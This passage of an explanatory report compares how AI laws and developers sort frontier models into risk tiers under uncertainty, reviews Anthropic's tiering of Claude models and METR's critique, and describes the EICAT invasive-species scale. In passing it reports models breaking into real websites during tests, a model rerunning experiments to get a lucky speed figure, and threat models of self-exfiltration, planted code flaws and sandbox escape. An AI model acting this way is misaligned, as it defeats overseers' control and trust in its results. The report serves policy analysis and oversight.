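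This is close to the rule-out standard that developers use, because the provider has to show that the model does not belong in the stricter class. A very large model therefore counts as a systemic-risk model if nobody can tell whether it presents systemic risk. For listed uses such as hiring, doubt tends to have the opposite effect. A hiring tool may well stay outside the high-risk class when it is unclear whether it poses a significant risk, because the provider's own assessment stands until an authority has sufficient reason to question it.

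The Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It needs only "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions, but it must state the facts and its reasons. The Act does not require the panel to report how its members were divided, though the listed contents of an alert do not rule out including a minority view.

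A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. This suits disagreements that new evidence could resolve, but a provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to court.

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class. The list shows only which models are included, not whether a provider's arguments nearly persuaded the Commission.

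A computation threshold leaves less to argue about, but the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations may cover models it was not meant to. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it and create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption. The Act still had the original figure in July 2026.

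### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet the Act's duties. Signing it is voluntary and doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, though companies can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The duties are binding, and since August the AI Office has been able to demand access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

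Signatories must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", and must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". For other systemic risks, signatories can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

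OpenAI wrote its three numbered tiers partly to comply with the Code, but it may have trouble meeting two of these requirements. It has published no tiers for manipulation, although the full framework it gives the AI Office may include some. Astra also meets the Critical cyber threshold, which OpenAI's top cyber tier closely follows, so Astra has reached every cyber tier unless OpenAI has since added a higher one.

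The Code sets no common tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must commit to their criteria in advance. Two signatories could therefore both follow the Code and still put equally capable models in different tiers.

When signatories apply their criteria, they must include a safety margin. It has to be "appropriate" and must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

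- **The sources of risk.** For example, a model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** The testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards.** People may find ways around them or switch them off.

The Code gives no formula for the size of the margin. Suppose a developer sets a tier's threshold at 60% on a test, and its earlier models typically scored ten points higher a few months after release, once users had found better ways to prompt them. With a ten-point margin, the developer would treat a new model as having reached the tier at 50%. The Code's reference to past accuracy gives developers a reason to keep records of such gains, but a developer testing a new kind of capability will have no records and will have to guess the margin.

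The Code lets signatories express more uncertainty than any of the other regimes here. They must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and can express the estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution" or in another adequate format. One of the Code's examples is a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros. Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. But a single word such as "moderate" is also an acceptable risk estimate, so a company can comply without expressing any uncertainty in the estimate itself.

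The final decision is binary, and a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must then send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision, details the safety margin and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Subject to confidentiality, the signatory must attach any available reports from independent evaluators who took part in the testing, though attaching them does not imply endorsement. Staff at the AI Office can therefore read an outside evaluator's dissent in the evaluator's own words.

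The Code has no similar rule for disagreement among a company's own staff. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Independent evaluators who get access to a model after its release are in a stronger position, because the company can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days if they follow its disclosure rules.

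### California and New York: a size cut-off and one definition of harm

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure, and imposes its full duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its single definition of catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

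The state requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers, but it doesn't rank models by danger itself. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. If the attorney general thinks a developer has broken its own framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk, the state can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A court might be able to decide whether the developer had broken the law without deciding how dangerous the model was.

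SB 53 allows developers to publish a range or a dissenting opinion but does not require it. Its size cut-offs leave little room for disagreement, but they can place equally dangerous models under different rules. For example, a company with $400 million in revenue has lighter duties than one with $600 million, even if their models are identical.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Someone would therefore have had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that made it less strict and brought it close to California's law. The New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

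### US federal practice in 2026

The US federal government has not published tiers for frontier models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

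If so, the scheme has two classes, models that a company may release freely and models that it may not, with no public threshold between them. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Government evaluators may well have recorded ranges or disagreed with one another, but outsiders cannot check.

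Outside auditors may make the process a little more visible. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. It is also unclear whether auditors will be able to say publicly that they disagree with a company about a model's risk.

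### Does the law need a single answer?

The case for a single class rests on legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them. A company about to release a model needs to know whether it must notify the Commission, and a probability doesn't settle that. A regulator can't impose part of a duty, and it should treat two companies in the same position the same way. The European Union delayed the high-risk rules by more than a year partly for this reason, since missing guidance and standards could have led to "divergent interpretation and uneven application".

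This is a good argument for reaching one decision, but a weaker one for keeping the doubt out of the record. Building codes assign each building a single earthquake design category, even though the hazard estimates behind it are uncertain. The US Supreme Court publishes dissenting opinions, and its rulings are still binding, though the EU's Court of Justice publishes no dissents. A record of doubt would also help regulators decide what to check again. If the Commission accepted one provider's rebuttal easily and another's only narrowly, it should probably recheck the second provider's model first.

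A written doubt can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. If a developer records a 30% chance that its model belongs in a higher tier, releases it under the lower tier's safeguards and then has an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer will quote the 30%. Companies that foresee this may tell their evaluators to write less down. SB 53 offers some protection, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The Code reduces the danger by having developers send the detailed report to a regulator instead of publishing it.

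It would help more if a rule specified how likely a higher class must be before its duties apply. A developer could then openly record a 30% chance that the higher class applies and show that it had followed the rule. The EU's tests for contested systems and models, "sufficient reason" and "sufficiently substantiated", include no number, so a provider that admits some doubt can't tell how much doubt would put its system or model in the stricter class.

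## What happened when evaluators of a frontier model disagreed?

Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to see a disagreement about a model's tier. The best-documented case concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research. Anthropic published its reasons for keeping the model in the lower tier in February 2026, and by the end of April METR had checked them claim by claim. The same question came up again with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next big advance in capability, along with new questions about hacking and biological weapons.

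### Why the tier of Opus 4.6 depended on a survey

At the time, a model reached Anthropic's higher tier for automated research if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic had planned to rule this out by showing that a model scored below the cut-off on each of several research tasks. It reported in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model had roughly reached those cut-offs. On one set of tasks, based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, the cut-off was 0.6 and the model scored 0.61. The designer of the tasks had chosen the cut-off by judgement, so a difference of 0.01 in either direction means little.

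Better supporting software could also raise the model's score above a cut-off. In one task, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work, and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. The model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard software and 427-fold with experimental software.

Because the tests could no longer rule out the tier, Anthropic used its impressions of the model on long, complex tasks and its survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic explained in its February Risk Report that it had deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had focused on heavy users. The respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. They also thought the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked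 the knowledge of the company needed to set priorities.

Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five, concluded that they had either judged a different threshold or since changed their minds, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the system card, Anthropic added that some of them thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify if it had powerful enough software around it. Anthropic left this out of the survey summary in the Risk Report, so that summary showed only a unanimous verdict.

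METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the verdict was not quite unanimous. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR thought the accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. One answer changes the numbers very little, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and the person it miscounted was one of the few who had not ruled the tier out at first.

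### METR's objections to the survey

METR graded each objection. A "significant" issue created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion, and a "minor" one was very unlikely to change the conclusion.

| Objection | METR's grade | METR's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every chance from 0% to 50% | Significant | Add an option below 1%, or accept any percentage |
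| People may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Report other evidence too, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic questioned only the people who gave higher answers | Minor | None specified |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more people, and state how much access to the model they had |

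The worst of these flaws is probably that the lowest answer covered such a wide range of probabilities. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model likely to qualify. Few people would rule out a tier if there were a 40% chance that the model qualified for it.

The objection about wording covered the survey's title and introduction as well as the phrase "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had named the higher tier in the title, and opened by telling staff that their answers would be one of its main inputs in ruling that tier in or out. METR accepted that stating the purpose was not improper, but thought it might make people somewhat more likely to give the answer that ruled the tier out.

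METR worried about the follow-up because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even a neutral follow-up biases the count if it goes only to people who gave one of the answers. Anthropic did not go back to the eleven people who gave low answers, so nobody would have found out if two of them had also misread the question. The follow-up could therefore only lower the number of people who thought the model might qualify.

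A sample of 16 is also too small to rule out substantial disagreement. If Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and none of them thought the model would qualify, as many as 17% of its staff could still have thought so, at the 95% confidence level. METR may have graded the small sample as a minor problem because more answers would not have fixed the wide bottom category.

METR also had two significant objections to the rest of the argument. It said that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, and it wanted an explicit case for using AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to use this indicator, but suggested comparing models with human experts in each field to support it.

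### Agreement on the tier but not on the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR also relied on its own tests and on the model's record in public use. Without evidence beyond the report, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have upgraded some objections to "critical" if the answers had not reassured it.

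Some of that evidence, such as the months of uneventful use that could reassure METR in April, did not exist when Anthropic chose the tier in early February. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 was in the right tier, but it does little to show whether Anthropic knew enough at the time to put it there.

Because METR thought the evidence was weak, not that the tier was wrong, the remedy was a better assessment before the next model rather than stronger safeguards on Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card. He thought Anthropic had been right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its decision process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for a later model such as Opus 5.

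METR could express both views because it graded the reasoning, the information and its own agreement separately for each main claim. If it had been asked only whether it accepted the tier, it would have had to answer yes.

### The limits of METR's review

Anthropic had the power to veto publication of the review. METR said this was because the process was still a pilot, and it wants Anthropic to be able to remove only sensitive information from future reviews. Anthropic removed nothing from this one. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never been published. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften its criticism in advance, and outsiders cannot tell whether METR did.

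METR also had to take some things on trust. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five staff. It did not closely investigate whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

The review was also limited to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its own staff on 24 February, ten days before the review officially began, so METR's reassurance never applied to the most capable model Anthropic was using.

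METR wrote two versions of its review of Anthropic's report. In the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first published it, METR graded Anthropic's miscounting of an answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscount, and so had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated version's summary does not mention the miscount. METR recommends the original.

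### The same question about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) includes a similar survey of 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not hold such a dialogue.

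Publishing people's initial answers was an improvement, because readers could see that staff disagreed. The answers also cast doubt on the survey. Before any follow-up, five of 16 people (31%) had not ruled out Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the figure was four or five of 18 (22% or 28%), depending on whether the person who thought it already qualified was one of the four. Yet outside testers found Mythos Preview much better at research. When they gave both models a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The two surveys may have used different people and slightly different questions, but a survey that gives similar results for such different models probably doesn't measure capability very well.

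By April the dissenting answers also mattered less for the tier, because Anthropic had replaced the old threshold. To meet the new one, a model had to be able to substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Someone could believe that Mythos Preview matched an entry-level researcher and still agree that it fell short of the new threshold.

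Anthropic decided that the model did fall short, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement based on conversations with employees and observation of their work, and Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for it. Anthropic gave examples of the model's failures, though these don't show how often it failed. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and kept finding errors after twice asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most on identical code, to get a lucky speed measurement.

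Anthropic's measurements of progress could have supported either tier. A doubling of the rate of progress would have met the threshold if AI had caused it. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score and compared the score's recent rate of increase with its earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the turning point.

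The tier therefore depended on what had caused the acceleration. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research done without much help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the research was sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail. Anthropic also argued that Mythos Preview was not yet speeding up progress enough to double its pace. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so Anthropic put the overall gain in progress below a factor of two. By its estimate, doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

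An outsider could accept every measurement and still reject the tier because they doubt Anthropic's explanation for the acceleration. More benchmarks might narrow the range of 1.86 to 4.3, but they would not show whether people or AI caused the acceleration.

Anthropic has since assigned some models to risk tiers by comparing them with earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. This saves a lot of work, but if Anthropic was wrong about the earlier model, it may be wrong about the later one too.

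### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's staff found that it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks. The model also solved every challenge in Anthropic's version of one public hacking benchmark, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much about leading models from that benchmark.

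Outside testers had more mixed results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private simulated attacks, and it broke through a simulated company network, a job they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The testers' results suggested that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself, while Anthropic's suggested that it could defeat some of the best-protected software in the world.

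Part of the difference may be that they tested different versions of the model. The outside testers had an early snapshot, a copy saved partway through development, while Anthropic's main results came from the final version. Snapshots can differ in ability. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, some snapshots did better on biological and chemical tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, and it used the highest score from any of them.

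The two groups also set different tasks, finding flaws in a browser and escaping from a sandbox. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, the browser's own sandbox was switched off. The outside testers also limited how much text the model could process, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit, so Anthropic described their results as a lower bound.

Running the same tests on both versions would have been the simplest way to separate these explanations. Anthropic did something like this for biology, where trials with human participants also had to use an early snapshot because they were slow. It compared the two versions on automated tests and concluded that their relevant abilities were similar. It published no such comparison alongside the outside hacking results, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap came from the difference between versions.

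A gap this wide could have changed the tier under a policy such as OpenAI's. To reach OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, a model must be able to attack many well-protected systems without human help. An evaluator who saw only the outside results would have had good reason to place Mythos Preview below that threshold, while Anthropic's own findings suggest the model may reach it. However, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. The company restricted the model anyway and noted that its policy had not required this.

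### A weapons threshold that Anthropic did not want to read literally

The system card for Mythos Preview also exposed a problem with a threshold's wording. The higher of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds then covered models that could "significantly help" moderately well-funded, expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models met this threshold, because they made such teams more productive in general. It had meant a much larger gain, like that from constant access to a world-leading expert.

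Anthropic interpreted the threshold as it had intended and placed the model below it. In trials, people with doctorates in biology used the model to construct a catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan without critical flaws, though experts could consistently produce largely workable plans. Anthropic also said it would probably revise the threshold's wording, and the current version refers to replacing scarce human experts.

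There is a good case for the change, because a threshold that many ordinary models meet cannot separate dangerous models from the rest. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz worried that the new wording covered only one way a model could help. He also thought developers should usually honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, since the point of committing in advance is to stop people from reasoning their way out later. An evaluator who applied the old wording as written would have put Mythos Preview in the higher tier, and no further test of the model could have proved that evaluator wrong.

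The lower weapons threshold, which concerns known weapons, has been easier to handle because Anthropic applies the safeguards without first settling whether a model passes it. Anthropic wrote of Mythos Preview that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold", and applied the safeguards as though the model did. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise treats the model as having the lower capability but not the higher one.

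Anthropic's weapons-planning trial with Claude Opus 4 could not firmly establish whether the model's effect was above the company's threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times the score of people without the model. The result was about 2.5 times, but the margin of error ran from about 2.0 to 3.0 times.

Anthropic would still have some doubts about weapons risks even if it could measure its models perfectly. After testing Opus 4.6, it reported that it had a limited understanding of who might try to build new weapons and what help they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Resolving these doubts would take help from governments or others who hold that information.

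### How the ratings changed in the August 2026 Risk Report

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the same risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, an increase that the label alone would not have shown. The August report, published on the 14th, covered events up to 15 July and raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

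Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic itself says, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the report, that its argument supports a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" in "an abundance of caution" because of "increased uncertainty".

The accounts may be compatible. During tests, some of Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet and broke into real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. These incidents are evidence about the models, but they also make it harder to trust Anthropic's monitoring, and much of the company's argument assumes that it would notice serious misbehaviour.

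Anthropic's argument divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each part it multiplies three things:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic stated its main conclusions in words such as "very unlikely" rather than numbers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much extra uncertainty it took to move the result from "very low" to "low". The new label also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or is just less sure that they are safe.

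Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating but not with much of the reasoning. Anthropic had considered eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code. He doubted that ruling out eight ways chosen in advance could exclude all the others, and he was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a model from escaping. He would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted nearly all the claims, because the whole argument could be wrong.

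The February and August ratings may not cover quite the same harms. In February, Anthropic included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By Mowshowitz's account, the August report excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Excluding a source of harm should lower a rating if nothing else changes, so the true increase in risk may be slightly larger than the increase in the ratings.

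The report also described a stronger internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. On Anthropic's combined capability score, it was only about a month's normal progress ahead. Its lead looked large, however, on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, where it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspected that the combined score was too low because Anthropic had built the model for internal work rather than general use.

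The trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not requested an outside review of the report by the time it was published, and Mowshowitz urged the trust to request one next time.

Anthropic rated the risk from both known and new types of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones, according to a summary carried by Webull, a trading platform. In February it had rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because it ran filters that block help with making them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse. But it had based the February rating partly on protections that were partly switched off at the time, so an evaluator could have chosen the correct tier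 for the model and still misjudged the risk.

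## How do scientists who score invasive species record their doubts?

Outsiders could not work out how Anthropic got from its evidence to "low" rather than "very low". Ecologists who rate the harm done by invasive species publish their rules, the evidence for each rating and a label showing how sure they are of it. Researchers have also tested whether people who follow the same rules give the same ratings, and found that they often do not.

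### Five levels of harm

An alien species is one that people have moved, deliberately or by accident, beyond its natural range. The Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT) sorts such species, and smaller groups such as subspecies, by the worst harm they have done to native wildlife. Blackburn, Essl and colleagues (2014), in *A Unified Classification of Alien Species Based on the Magnitude of their Environmental Impacts*, proposed the scheme. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which also runs the Red List of threatened species, adopted it in February 2020. In its standard, IUCN (2020) defines five levels, which it calls impact categories:

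| Level | Worst known effect on native species |
|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | No detectable effect on how individuals grow, survive or reproduce |
| Minor | Individuals do worse, but no population shrinks |
| Moderate | At least one population shrinks |
| Major | At least one species disappears from an area, but would return naturally if the alien species were gone |
| Massive | At least one species disappears from an area, or from the world, and would not return naturally |

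Harm counts as Major rather than Massive only if the native species is likely to return within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, without extra human help. Each step up the scale involves a different kind of harm, so assessors can look for something more definite than a "significant" effect.

If a species lives wild outside its natural range but there is too little evidence to score it, assessors put it in a separate category, Data Deficient, much like the one on the Red List. Minimal Concern, the lowest level, is only for species whose effects on native individuals someone has studied without detecting any harm, so an unstudied species gets no level.

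Unlike a risk tier, an EICAT level has no safeguards or duties attached. IUCN warns that EICAT is not a risk assessment and that nobody should set priorities from it alone, because it leaves out factors such as how a species might reach a new place.

A companion scheme, the Socio-Economic Impact Classification of Alien Taxa (SEICAT), rates the harm an alien species does to people by how much they cut back an activity or whether they give it up. *Understanding uncertainty in the Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (ICAT) assessments* (Probert, Volery and colleagues, 2020) explains that SEICAT has the same structure as EICAT but relies more on interviews and press reports. People can say why they stopped doing something, so the cause may be easier to establish than the cause of a decline in wildlife. But the few people a researcher interviews may not represent their community.

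### From published reports to a single level

IUCN (2020) explains how to score a species in separate guidelines. Assessors search for every report of the species' effects, published or not, and score each relevant one separately. They may not extrapolate, so they cannot score a shrinking population as a future extinction. If it is unclear whether the alien species was the main cause of the harm, they assume that it was.

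The assessor puts each report in the most likely level and adds a confidence label, with a rough probability that the level is correct:

- **High:** about 90%.
- **Medium:** about 65–75%.
- **Low:** about 35%, so the chosen level is more likely to be wrong than right.

The label depends on whether something else could have caused the harm, whether the study could have detected a higher or lower level of harm, how direct and reliable the data are, whether the study covered a suitable area and period, and whether the evidence is consistent. The label covers only epistemic uncertainty. IUCN calls the probabilities "arbitrary (but indicative)", which means they do not come from a record of how often assessors have been right.

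Scientists then assign the species the highest level that any report supports, even if only one adequate study supports it. They also assign it that report's confidence label, or the highest label among the reports if several support that level.

Here is how the rules would apply to an imaginary alien fish that people have released into several lakes:

| Report | Level | Confidence | Main reason for the label |
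|---|---|---|---|
| Native trout grow more slowly where the fish is present, but nobody counted the trout | Minor | Medium | The study could not have detected a shrinking population |
| Native frogs declined over 12 years after the fish arrived, but not in similar lakes without it | Moderate | High | Direct counts over a suitable period, with a comparison |
| Native minnows have vanished from one lake, though they could return from a nearby stream; pollution rose at the same time | Major | Low | The pollution would probably have killed the minnows anyway |
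| The fish eats the same insects as native trout | Not scored | None | A shared diet does not show harm |

The final result is "Major, low confidence". This label does not show that most of the doubt is about whether the level should be lower. It also does not reflect the frog study, which is strong evidence that the fish has done at least Moderate harm. Readers can find that study in the supporting documents, where assessors must list every impact with its own label. Someone who sees only the final result might wrongly conclude that the evidence against the fish is weak.

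### Spreading a label over neighbouring levels

IUCN's guidelines suggest a way to turn a level and its label into a probability for each of the five levels. The method uses the beta distribution, a family of curves that run from 0 to 1 and can be narrow or wide:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts, one for each level.
2. Choose a curve that peaks at the assigned level, and make it wider if confidence is lower.
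3. Read the height of the curve at the middle of each part, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
4. Divide each height by the total, so that the five results add up to one.

For a Moderate rating the curve is symmetrical, and its height at a point x is proportional to (x(1 − x))<sup>a−1</sup>. The number a sets the width, because the variance of the curve is 1/(4(2a + 1)). IUCN gives variances of about 0.007, 0.011 and 0.038 for high, medium and low confidence, which make a about 17.4, 10.9 and 2.8. With high confidence, the curve is then only 5.8% as high at Minor or Major as it is at Moderate. The probability of Moderate is therefore 1/(1 + 0.058 + 0.058), or 90%. The same calculation for the other labels gives:

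| Confidence in a Moderate rating | Minimal | Minor | Moderate | Major | Massive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | <1% | 5% | 90% | 5% | <1% |
| Medium | <1% | 13% | 74% | 13% | <1% |
| Low | 6% | 26% | 36% | 26% | 6% |

By this method, the frog study alone gives a 95% chance that the imaginary fish has done at least Moderate harm.

The method makes the labels easier to compare, but it cannot recover information that the assessor never recorded. Probert and colleagues point out that assessors are often unsure in only one direction. If a study shows that an alien species weakens native animals but the study does not count those animals, an assessor can be almost certain that the harm is at least Minor and have no idea whether it is worse. A medium label does not distinguish this from doubt about whether the animals were weaker at all. Probert and colleagues suggest recording the direction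 of the doubt for each report. IUCN advises assessors to check that the calculated probabilities match their own view.

Another solution is to ask experts for the probabilities directly, as Vernet, Trask and colleagues did in *Assessing invasion risks using EICAT-based expert elicitation* (2024). They were studying the Guam kingfisher, which then survived only in captivity. Conservationists were considering releasing it on islands where it had never lived and would be an alien species. For each island and each kind of harm, such as predation or disease, experts divided 100% among the five EICAT levels. They also stated how confident they were in their own knowledge. Of the 40 experts invited, 21 took part.

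The experts generally agreed that the bird might do harm through predation, competition and disease, but disagreed about how much. The risk appeared lowest at Palmyra Atoll, so the team chose that site for more detailed study. The team could therefore compare the sites without making the experts agree on a level of harm. However, the experts were forecasting harm, whereas EICAT normally rates harm that has already happened.

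### Do assessors agree?

The most detailed test of EICAT is by Clarke, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Options for reducing uncertainty in impact classification for alien species*. They chose 100 alien insect species that other sources often listed as invasive or harmful, so that there would probably be enough evidence to score. After the whole group had discussed the rules and practised together, two people independently assessed each species. The two assessments matched on the level of impact for only 34 species, on how the insect did its harm for 44, and on the confidence label for 32.

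Clarke and colleagues then clarified the guidelines and showed the assessors each other's results. The assessors could keep or change their answers, but had to justify their choice. Agreement rose to 70% on the level and to 65% on how the insect caused harm. Of the 30 remaining disagreements about the level, 22 involved neighbouring categories.

The assessors got clearer guidelines and each other's answers at the same time, so the study cannot show which helped more. Some assessors may also have deferred to their partners. But many of the original disagreements had causes that a second look could fix. The most common was that the assessors had found different studies, which can easily happen when a search for one insect could return about 14,000 results. One assessor had accidentally used evidence about a different beetle.

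Two assessors still disagreed about the Mediterranean pine beetle after a second look. All the evidence of harm outside its natural range came from managed timber plantations. One assessor thought this didn't count and rated the beetle Data Deficient, while the other rated it Massive. They disagreed because the rules did not make clear whether plantations counted. IUCN's 2020 standard includes managed land, but counts only harm to native species.

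Even the threshold between Minor and Moderate, which looks definite, was hard to apply. Animals in worse condition will often die younger or have fewer young, so harm to individuals (Minor) tends to become harm to the population (Moderate). Clarke and colleagues also noticed that a species could be rated Minor either because a study had looked for a shrinking population and not found one, or because nobody had looked. They proposed a decision tree that makes assessors state which reason applied. The 2020 guidelines partly deal with this by allowing a high confidence label only when a study could have detected a different level of harm.

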